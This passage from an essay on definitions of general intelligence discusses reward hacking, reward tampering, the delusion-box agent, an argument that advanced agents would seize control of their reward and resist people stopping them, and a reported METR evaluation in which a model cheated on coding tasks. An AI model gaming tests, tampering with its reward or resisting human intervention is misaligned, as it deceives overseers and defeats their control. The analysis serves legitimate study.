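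Testing a system on a new goal is harder than one would expect from the formula. Legg and Hutter point out that when a tester guides an animal with rewards, solving the task is confounded with learning what the task is. A rat that fails to press a lever may be unable to press it, or may not have discovered that pressing it brings food. A machine that has to infer its goal from its reward can fail for the same two reasons.

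Many AI systems also stop learning from reward when their training ends, as Chen notes. If a tester then rewards such a system for something else, its behaviour won't change, so the tester has to state the new goal in words. Legg and Hutter's framework can accommodate this kind of test if the instruction is treated as an observation and the tester's mark as the reward. A low mark could mean that the system was unable to do the task, misunderstood the instruction, or was pursuing something else. A high mark can also be misleading if the system found a way to get it without doing the task.

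### When the reward rises but the goal is missed

Chen imagines a robot that is rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes, so it dirties clean clothes to wash them again. Suppose a robot that doesn't do this washes ten loads a week and gets ten points, while Chen's robot washes fifty and gets fifty. Chen's robot is five times as good at collecting reward, but it wastes water, wears out the clothes and does nothing extra for its owner.

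Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designer did not intend. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that measures or delivers the reward. A robot that changed its own points counter without washing anything would be tampering.

The many-goals formula doesn't favour the honest robot either, because it also counts only reward. In the environment where the owner gives a point per load, the dishonest robot has the higher value, which raises its universal intelligence. If the relevant goal is the owner's, both formulas disagree with the informal many-goals definition, "ability to achieve goals". A tester using the informal definition could ignore the points and check the clothes, the water bill and the wear.

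Legg and Hutter acknowledged an extreme version of this problem. They wrote that their framework would become meaningless if an agent had complete control over its rewards, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward all the time. They suggested that the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

Making the reward part of the environment avoids giving the agent direct control over it, but the agent can still affect its environment. Some computable environments contain a switch that sets the reward to its maximum. The best policy there is to find the switch and press it, which is success under the formula.

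#### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied agents modelled on AIXI that have a "delusion box", which lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. An agent that learns from reward can use the box to make every reward the highest possible. After that, it has nothing to gain from the outside world except its own continued existence. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable circumstances, it would behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

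"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares a reward-maximising agent with three others, which seek to reach a goal, to predict their observations, or to gain knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves entirely as intended, because observations that an agent makes up itself teach it little about the world.

If the pebble-collecting agent had a delusion box, it could receive the reward for a billion pebbles a day without picking one up. Measured by reward, it would do as well as the agent that founded a quarrying company. Silver and colleagues' argument that a rich world requires many abilities would then fail, because the agent would need only enough ability to operate the box and protect itself. The ability needed for protection might range from little to a lot, depending on how dangerous the world was.

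#### When would an agent interfere with its reward?

Ring and Orseau gave their agents the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for a way to interfere with its reward even if nobody gave it a box.

The argument starts from an ambiguity about what determines an agent's reward. Suppose a screen shows a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. All the agent's past experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward depends on the number on the screen and the hypothesis that it depends on whatever number the camera reads. The agent could find out which is right by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward depends on what the camera reads, the card brings the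 maximum reward, and the agent then has a reason to keep it there and to stop anyone from taking it away.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect this only under certain conditions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally, and understands when an experiment is worth its cost.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis that its designers intended.
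- The experiment that would settle the matter is cheap.
- Its environment gives it some possible way to interfere.
- It is capable enough to get past people who try to stop it.

Each condition can fail. A Go program that can only place stones cannot reach the computer that records its wins. An agent with a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis might never consider the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne think such a bias is unlikely to arise by itself. This is probably the easiest of their conditions to dispute, because it depends on what a system learns in training.

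#### Does a trained system want reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained with reward need not come to want reward. In common training methods, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the system, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. If a robot gets a reward when it washes dirty clothes, training may strengthen its tendency to look for dirty clothes and wash them. The robot need not have a concept of reward or pursue it.

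On this view, a trained robot might understand that it could tamper with its points counter and still not do it. If it never tampered during training, training never strengthened a tendency to tamper. The robot might also avoid the extra points because it foresees that they would change what it cares about. Many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason, so Legg and Hutter's comparison supports a different conclusion here.

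Turner's argument doesn't apply to AIXI, which by definition chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It also doesn't rule out that training could produce a system that seeks reward. If paying attention to how its points are awarded helps a robot earn more of them, training could strengthen that attention. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe an agent that plans rationally around its hypotheses about reward, and Turner doubts that ordinary training will produce one. Experiments on trained systems would be better evidence on whether it does than the behaviour of AIXI.

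If Turner is right, the definitions disagree even about a well-behaved system. Suppose we offer a delusion box to a robot that cares about clean clothes. It refuses, because the box would only make the clothes look clean. It earns less reward than a robot that accepts, so both formulas give it a lower score, although it did what both it and its owner wanted. A definition based on achieving goals would count the refusal as intelligent.

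### Three figures for one model

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered a practical version of this problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then estimated the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a person needs.

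METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the rules. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model that it had tested with the same software. The estimate of the time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
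|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, although both describe the same model. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

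If we think of the test score as a reward, counting the cheating as success judges the model as a reward-maximiser, for which only the score matters. Counting the cheating as failure, as METR usually does, judges the model by the goal the testers had in mind. METR's usual practice makes more sense for someone who wants working software, because a program that only appears to pass its tests is of no use to them.

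But the lowest figure isn't a clean measure of ability either. It counts every run in which the model cheated as a failure, though the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. As with the rat and the lever, the result doesn't separate what the model can do from what it was trying to do. Any cheating that METR missed would count as success and make the estimate too high.

The highest figure, 270 hours, is even harder to interpret. The longest tasks in the test take people about a day, and METR says the estimate is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. It may mainly reflect how many of the long tasks had weaknesses that the model could find. Finding a weakness takes some skill, but not necessarily the skill needed for a seven-week software project.

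When METR left out the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. It based this on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

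The test doesn't show why the model cheated. It might have been trying to get a high score, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne would expect of a more advanced agent. Or its training might have strengthened a habit of taking shortcuts, which would fit Turner's account. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may partly depend on the test.

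### Comparing the definitions by Carnap's criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar dispute in the middle of the twentieth century, when scholars could not agree on a definition of probability. He argued that when we replace a vague everyday concept with an exact scientific one, we should ask only whether the new concept is more satisfactory than the alternatives, not whether it is correct. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales and seals, but zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded them because it was more useful for science.

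Carnap judged such replacements by four criteria. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, and fruitful, which means useful for stating general laws. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria allow. Chen applies these criteria to six definitions of intelligence, including reward maximisation, which he takes from Silver and colleagues, and Legg and Hutter's definition, which he treats as a form of adaptation to the environment. His comparison is a preprint by a single author, and the verdicts are his own judgements:

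| Criterion | Maximising reward | Achieving goals in many environments |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the everyday concept | Poor, because it favours short-sighted and single-minded agents | Poor, because it includes bacteria and neglects planning |
| Exactness | Clear notation, but "reward" means different things for people and machines | Can be high if we measure how far a learned skill extends to new settings |
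| Fruitfulness | Useful for comparing AI systems with each other, but not with people | Limited, because nobody can test every environment |
| Simplicity | Among the best | Very good |

Chen argues that reward maximisation favours short-sighted agents, using the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have more marshmallows if they waited. He says that an agent that grabs its reward at every stage would count as more intelligent than a child who waits. This is a mistake if the agent aims to maximise its total reward, as it does for Silver and colleagues, because a child who waits for two marshmallows gets a larger total than one who eats a single marshmallow now.

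Chen partly anticipates this reply. He says that if we judge by the total, we can't tell whether the child foresaw the result or was just lucky. That is a fair objection to a single trial, but luck tends to average out over many trials, especially if the trials differ, because a fixed habit of waiting will fail in some of them. This favours testing agents in many environments.

His claim that the many-goals definition neglects planning is also doubtful. It may be true of some ideas of adaptation, but Legg and Hutter's formula includes environments such as the playground slide, where an agent that can't plan loses reward.

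Chen has a stronger case when he says that adaptation covers too much. Some viruses can infect several species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing temperatures and high pressures. But survival is only one goal, and a tardigrade would presumably do badly at any other. The example therefore counts against a definition that varies only the environment, and much less against one that also varies the goal.

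Chen's most serious objection concerns comparisons between people and machines. Suppose a person and a machine play a puzzle game, and the machine is designed to aim only for points while the person cares more about enjoying the game. If the machine scores higher, we don't know whether it is more intelligent or the person just cared less about points. We can't compare their internal rewards instead, because nobody knows how to measure a person's. Chen raises this against reward maximisation, but it applies equally to Legg and Hutter's formula, which also assumes that every agent pursues the reward on offer.

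Chen writes that the view of intelligence as adaptation is one of the closest to a consensus among researchers. He cites a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis in which 56% of respondents agreed with the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions in the survey. But Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, and Legg and Hutter left out limits on resources. The survey therefore doesn't show that 56% would accept Legg and Hutter's definition.

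Chen prefers a third definition, in which intelligence combines predicting the future accurately with being able to benefit from those predictions. He suggests testing a laundry robot in a simulated world with changeable weather. The tester would ask the robot when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, then check how wet they are. Somebody still has to decide that dry clothes are the benefit, and a robot that tampered with the moisture sensor could get a perfect result with wet clothes.

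## Is general intelligence a matter of what a system does or of what it is?

Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". They define intelligence by an agent's interactions with its environment, partly to keep the definition simple and general, and partly because they think what matters in practice is how well something works. Philosophers had criticised this kind of view long before 2007, and Legg and Hutter reply to the two best-known objections.

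### The look-up table and the Chinese room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an enormous table. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, yet it seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter admit that the example is worrying and threatens every test based only on behaviour, including theirs. They reply that an agent with very high universal intelligence can solve a huge range of problems, and that they don't care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly inefficient table.

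A table can cover environments that its makers never foresaw, because its entries list histories rather than environments. Each round of the Two Coins Game has three possible results, so a table for a hundred rounds needs about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ entries, one for every run of results that a player might have seen before making a guess. These entries give it a guess for any pair of coins. If they were well chosen, the table would start by guessing "one" and switch to "two" after seeing a lot of heads, just as a learner would. Nobody could build it, and a table for two hundred rounds would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

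In principle, a finite table could even get a nearly perfect score on universal intelligence. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the rewards after the first n rounds add less and less to the score as n grows. If there are finitely many possible observations and rewards, a long enough table could list what AIXI would do in the first n rounds and come as close as we like to AIXI's score.

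But to choose good entries for 10⁴⁷ histories, the table's makers would need a method for working out the best guess after each one, and a program that used this method would be the kind of learner that the table imitates. It seems natural to say that making the table required the intelligence, but that is a judgement about where the ability came from, which Legg and Hutter's definition ignores. Someone who only wants to use the finished table has no reason to care about its origin either.

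The inner workings matter more when we don't know whether the table is complete. Suppose a table and a learner have both played a thousand games well. We can expect the learner to do well in the next game, because its method applies there too, but the table may lack an entry it needs. Legg and Hutter's reply is about agents that have a very high score by definition. A tester who can try only a sample of environments can't be certain that an agent has such a score, so knowing how the agent works is useful evidence about what it will do.

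The philosopher John Searle made the other attack in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle argued that a computer running a program wouldn't understand anything either.

Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding makes no difference to performance, it has no practical importance, and it isn't clear to them how anyone would define it. If it does make a difference in some well-defined situation, they argue, universal intelligence already measures it in part, because the formula covers performance in all such situations. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and creativity, without denying that these exist.

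This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the formula misses an ability, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that intelligence consists of understanding, whatever its effects. Legg and Hutter say they aim to build powerful and flexible machines, and a functional definition suits that aim. Searle wanted to know whether a machine could have a mind. He could be right that nobody in the room understands Chinese even if Legg and Hutter are right that the room is as useful as a Chinese speaker.

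### Getting reward and wanting it

The single-reward definition also leaves the question open, because "maximises reward" has two meanings. It can mean that a system's behaviour collects as much reward as possible, or that the system is trying to get reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* quotes the field's standard textbook, in which Sutton and Andrew Barto explain that an agent with the goal of maximising reward is always trying to get more of it but may never reach the maximum. A system can also reach the maximum expected reward without trying to do anything, as the machine with the jammed key does when the coins are fair.

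Only the second meaning is a claim about agency. Silver and colleagues say they do not delve into the nature of the agent, and their hypothesis needs only the first meaning. The hypothesis could be true even if no system ever wanted reward.

One can also describe a goal as a reward without knowing whose goal it is. Bowling and colleagues distinguish "subjective" goals, which are the agent's own, from "objective" goals, which are its designer's. If the goal is subjective, the agent can work out its reward from its own observations. If the goal is objective, the designer sends the reward, and may see things that the agent can't. In the example with two rooms and two buttons, an agent that sees only which room it is in can't tell whether it has pressed the same colour twice, but a designer who is watching can, and can reward it accordingly.

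Bowling and colleagues' theorem on which goals a reward can express covers both the goals people set for a system and any goals the system itself has. So a reward could perfectly describe a laundry robot owner's goal of having clean clothes without showing whether the robot has that goal, or any goal. Reinforcement learning offers little help here because, as "Three Dogmas" points out, it has no standard model of an agent, only particular algorithms that an agent might use.

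Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the many-goals definition assumes an agent that already has a clear boundary and a goal, when living things have to develop both. They think general intelligence begins with finding problems, before solving them. A tester couldn't get around the objection by giving an agent a "universal goal" that included every other goal, because whatever served one part of it would harm another. Weinbaum and Veitas propose to study how a system comes to distinguish objects and acquire goals.

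Weinbaum and Veitas are right that both definitions overlook something we admire in people. A scientist who picks a fruitful question seems more intelligent than one who is equally good at answering questions but has to wait for someone else to ask them. But they accept that nobody can ever speak clearly about their alternative, and they give no way to tell which of two systems has more of it. They also claim that Legg and Hutter's definition excludes environments that contain other intelligent agents. This seems wrong, because the formula covers every computable environment that keeps rewards within the limit, and such an environment can include another agent that runs as a computer program.

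### How could we tell whether a system has goals?

Researchers still don't agree on what an AI agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's definition stresses doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses a language model's control over its own processes and tools. The paper reviews tests for five features: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. A system can have a lot of one and little of another. If general intelligence requires a system to have its own goals, then goal-directed behaviour is the most important of the five, and there are several ideas about how to detect it.

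#### Goals as the best explanation

Dennett's answer is that a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a device, by stating which output it gives for each input, or as an agent, by stating what it is trying to optimise. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour.

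Suppose an object moves left or right along a corridor of 25 squares. We start it from ten different squares, some on each side of square 9, and it always steps towards square 9. If the object is a device with an arbitrary built-in move for each square, the chance of seeing this is 1 in 1,024. If it is an agent that is equally likely to be heading for any of the 25 squares and steps the right way 90% of the time, the chance is at least 1 in 72. If we thought both descriptions equally likely at first, we should now think the object at least 14 times as likely to be the agent as the device. We would not need to describe an object that always moves left as an agent, because the rule "always move left" predicts every step.

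Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because the result depends on which goals and devices we considered likely to begin with. They illustrated the method in a toy grid world. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes this limit, attempts experiments in more complex environments, and examines a policy's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

A measure of goal-directedness should allow for behaviour that falls short of the goal, as it often does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a way to score how far a system is directed towards a known goal. For each possible level of success, it takes the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The score depends on how accurate the predictions are from whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

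We can try this on the two players in the coin game, taking money as the goal. With fair coins, the most successful policy always guesses "one", which perfectly predicts both the thoughtful player and the jammed machine. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads four times in five. The thoughtful player changes to "two", and the most successful policy still predicts all of that player's guesses. The machine keeps guessing "one", and none of the policies gives that guess a probability above about 33.4%, compared with 33.3% for picking one of the three guesses at random. Taking money as the goal therefore barely helps us predict the machine.

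The measure gives a high score even to a player who always picks the guess most likely to lose, because the least successful policy predicts this behaviour perfectly. The score shows that the player's behaviour is organised around money, but finding out whether the player wants more money or less takes a further check.

Both methods use only behaviour, so they would give the same result for Block's table and the learner it imitates. If having a goal just means that a goal best explains what a system does, then even agency is a matter of outputs. Defining general intelligence by agency clearly differs from defining it by outputs only if agency depends on something more, such as how the system produces its behaviour.

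#### Goals as causes

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. It distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit by the ability to generate actions towards an objective. To test for this difference in rats, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some. The rat then stops pressing if it was doing so to get the food, but continues if it was acting from habit.

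The same idea works for machines if we can change what an action leads to, or how much the outcome is worth, and the machine can find out about the change. If we tell a robot that the washing machine is now leaking oil, it should stop loading clothes if its goal is to clean them, whereas a robot that loads them out of habit would continue. But the test reveals goals only as far as the system understands the change, so a robot whose goal is to clean clothes would fail if it doesn't know that oil stains them.

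In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn from reward meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Those that also use a model of their environment to look ahead before acting have a more demanding kind, which he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. To apply this account, we would have to examine how a system learns and chooses, not just its record of success. The jammed machine clearly fails, because no result ever changes what it does. A system whose developers have switched off its learning is harder to judge, because feedback shaped its habits but no longer changes them.

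#### Agency relative to a frame

David Abel and other reinforcement learning researchers doubt that any of these tests could give an absolute answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), they argue that we can only measure agency relative to a frame of reference. They take an agent to be something that is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts. Whether a system meets each condition, they argue, depends on choices the observer makes.

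A thermostat shows what they mean. The system is the source of the heat only if we draw its boundary to include the boiler as well as the thermostat. We can say that the thermostat adapts because it responds to changes in temperature, or that it doesn't because it always follows the same rule. Under this account, a tester has to state the frame before measuring anything, just as Majumdar thinks we have to state the tasks before calling a system general. Some frames are still more useful than others. A boundary that splits a robot's brain in half, for example, would make it very hard to predict what the robot will do.

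### What broad success implies about the inside

Even if behaviour can't show whose goals a system has, it might show something else about what is inside. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that is competent at enough goals with several steps must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an intelligent machine could do without such a model and simply react to what it sensed, because the world is its own best model.

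*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another.

#### The assumptions and the bound

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
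- The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state of the environment and never acts at random.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences.
- The agent's chance of success at each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be an estimate that we work out purely from the agent's choices. The error is then limited by

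|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent always has at least 90% of the best possible chance of success. We can estimate P to within 0.075 if the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and to within 0.0075 if it can handle goals with 10,001. An agent that has only 10% of the best possible chance on goals with 10,001 subgoals still has to encode P to within about 0.022.

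Agents don't need to know much about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and an agent with a 10% failure rate can handle 1,001 subgoals, the error can be as large as 0.0015, which is more than the probability, so the agent may not know that the event can happen.

#### How to read a model from choices

Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and we want to find this out from the robot's behaviour. We give it a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a left-hand button and then have the door open at most k times in a hundred pushes, or press a right-hand button and then have the door open more than k times. The robot can't control the door, so it can only choose the more likely option. If k is 10, it should press the right-hand button, and if k is 60, the left-hand one. We raise k one step at a time and only need to see which button the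 robot presses first. A perfect robot changes buttons at k = 30, so we can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time.

We could recover the whole environment by asking similar questions about every action in every state. The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals like this one, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every possible goal.

The method doesn't work if the agent has to achieve every goal with its next step. Suppose a robot can choose between two buttons, and always presses the one more likely to open a door at once. We learn which button is better, but the robot would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that no other method can do better. They constructed a short-sighted agent that remains perfect at immediate goals whatever the probability is, so we can't infer the probability from its behaviour.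 An agent could therefore achieve many immediate goals without having a world model in this sense.

They also tested a version of their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every length, which violated one of the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, though a 20-state environment is far simpler than the real world.

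*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state of their environment. The proof requires an agent with more than half of the best possible chance of success. An agent that chooses between two options by tossing a coin already has at least half, and nothing can be inferred from its choices.

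In the extension to partial sight, the agent in the proof can wander at random after its first choice because it has no deadline, and it may achieve its goal without ever detecting that it has done so. Cifuentes acknowledges this and adds that the result might no longer hold if the agent also had to be fast.

#### Does the theorem rescue the functional view?

The theorem applies to Block's table too. If a table were competent at enough long goals, we could question it as we questioned the robot and work out the probabilities from its answers. The table would therefore have to contain information about the world, which makes it seem less of a trick than it did at first. But the theorem shows only that the information is somewhere in the policy. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, and doesn't settle deeper questions about what the agent knows.

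The theorem also leaves open whether an agent has goals of its own. Someone else supplies every goal, and an agent that does nothing until asked could meet all the assumptions. Broad success can therefore be evidence of what an agent has learned about the world without being evidence of what it wants.

This supports the many-goals definition more directly than the single-reward one, because the method works by giving one agent many different goals. We can't do that with an agent that can only collect pebbles. Such an agent may well have a world model, and Silver and colleagues would expect it to need one, but this theorem doesn't prove it. Legg and Hutter also vary the environment, and an earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt covers that case. It shows that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned which things cause which. Richens and colleagues show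 that adapting in this way takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed environment.

### Intelligence without agency

An agent may need a world model to achieve many goals, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors think a system can have an excellent world model without being an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would come up with theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would take account of how uncertain the theories are. The researchers propose this because they think highly capable systems with goals of their own could escape human control.

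Legg and Hutter's formula can score any system that produces outputs, but it would underrate a Scientist AI. Suppose we use the system's predictions as guesses in the Two Coins Game. With fair coins it always predicts one head, because that is the most likely result, even if the house starts to pay for wrong guesses. It then earns less than a player who switches to "none". The formula counts this as a lack of intelligence, although the system has a fully accurate model of the game and just doesn't choose its guesses to win.

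A short program could turn this system into a winner. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and a Scientist AI already has the model. The program would only need to query it for the guess that would earn the most under the new rule, and then make that guess. Nearly all the ability would come from the part without goals, which is a good argument that intelligence doesn't require agency. But other people could easily add such a program, which is a reason to worry about the proposal.

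Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also takes the scientist as his model but comes to the opposite conclusion. He considers a system an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system has to prioritise, plan and carry out useful experiments, which he says requires autonomy, agency and motives.

Science involves both drawing conclusions from data and deciding which data to collect. A system without goals could do some of the deciding too, by answering when a person asks which experiment would be most informative. Bennett might reply that the person then supplies the motives, so only the person and the system together make up a scientist. But the same is true of a human assistant who runs whatever experiments the head of the laboratory chooses, and we wouldn't conclude that the assistant lacks general intelligence.

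### Can software be intelligent on its own?

Bennett has a more basic objection to using either definition to rate a piece of software. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. The environment includes the people who wanted the job done. A change to f₂ or f₃ can turn success into failure, so he thinks claims about success based on f₁ alone are pointless.

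For example, suppose the same program controls two robots that catch falling cups. One has a fast processor and soft hands and catches nearly every cup. The other takes two seconds to compute each movement, so every cup breaks. We can't say how good the program is at catching cups without saying which robot it controls.

Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism". Descartes thought the mind acts on the body through the pineal gland in the brain, and Bennett thinks AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. He cites Leike and Hutter's result as support, because if a change of reference machine can make any software agent optimal, the score can't depend on the software alone.

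The objection only partly applies to Legg and Hutter. They define an agent by its policy, which is what the system actually does, so the policy already includes any effect of the hardware on the robot's actions. They also put the reward in the environment, as Bennett does with success. But their environments don't change until the agent acts, however long it takes, and they deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. Under that definition, the slow robot could catch every cup, because the cup would stay in the air until the robot had decided what to do.

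Bennett would rate the software, the hardware and the environment together. He says one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some it can't. This avoids weighting the tasks, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If one robot can cook and sew, and another can cook and drive, neither is more adaptable than the other.

He also stops treating goals as separate from intelligence, and takes a system's purpose to be what it does. This makes it hard to say that a system has failed. If a robot dirties clean clothes so that it can wash them again, doing so is part of its purpose by this definition, so it hasn't failed, even though its owner has good reason to complain. To describe what went wrong, we need to know the owner's goal as well as the robot's behaviour. If the robot has its own goal, such as collecting points, we need to know that too,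 because it explains why a better washing machine wouldn't help.

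## Do today's AI systems meet either definition?

Nobody can compute a model's universal intelligence, and nobody has measured the total reward a model earns over one long run in a complex environment. We therefore have to judge the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by narrower tests and by what we know about how companies make these models.

### Predicting text, then earning reward

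Developers first train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "She put the kettle on to make some", the network should give "tea" a high probability. If it doesn't, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make "tea" more likely next time. The network learns grammar, facts and ways of reasoning by imitating a vast amount of text written by people.

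Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, giving it many tasks, such as proving a theorem or fixing a bug, and rewarding it for good results. In some tasks the model can use tools, so it can run a program, read the error message and try again. Once the model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, and it keeps what it learns on a job only while that information remains in the text it can see.

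Critics who say that language models have no goals mostly have the prediction of text in mind, while defenders point to the reinforcement learning.

### Does a language model have a goal?

Sutton made the critics' case in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He quoted McCarthy's definition again and said that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" and that a system without one just behaves. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a real goal because predicting tokens doesn't change the world or influence which tokens arrive.

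Sutton also argued that a language model has no standard for right and wrong answers. A chess program wins or loses, which shows whether its moves were good, but a model in a conversation gets no such feedback on what it says. Patel objected that a model will predict how a user is likely to respond if we ask it to. Sutton doesn't count this as a prediction about the world, because the model won't change if the user responds differently than it predicted.

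Patel's best reply was that models trained by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly agreed. He said a model can have the goal of finding a mathematical proof, and its makers "in some way" give it that goal. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because a proof can be found by computation, whereas an agent can learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world only from experience.

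This concession weakens his case a good deal, because mathematics isn't the only exception. When a model edits a program and the program crashes, the model has changed something outside itself, and the crash shows the edit was wrong. A model that has trained on thousands of such tasks has learned from the consequences of its actions, even if they all took place inside a computer. Sutton's argument works well against a model that has only learned to predict text, but much less well against one that has also trained as an agent.

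Sutton's complaint that models stop learning is stronger. He said the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what their particular clients like rather than what clients like on average. Patel agreed that models will need to learn on the job. But a system can have a goal without being able to learn. A person who can no longer form lasting memories can still want a cup of tea and set about making one. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton now says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

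A reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* disputes Sutton's reading of McCarthy. The reader argues that the goals in McCarthy's definition don't have to be the system's own, because we can easily imagine an intelligent servant. Legg and Hutter's definition also allows for such a servant, since the tester decides what earns the reward.

### The argument that AGI has arrived

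In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment that Nature published in February 2026, University of California San Diego researchers Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models, which are even less independent than a servant, already have general intelligence.

The Comment starts from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Erika Johnson, who described the Comment for the university, explains that the criteria are breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. The Comment rejects any requirement that individual people don't meet, such as never making a mistake or mastering every subject.

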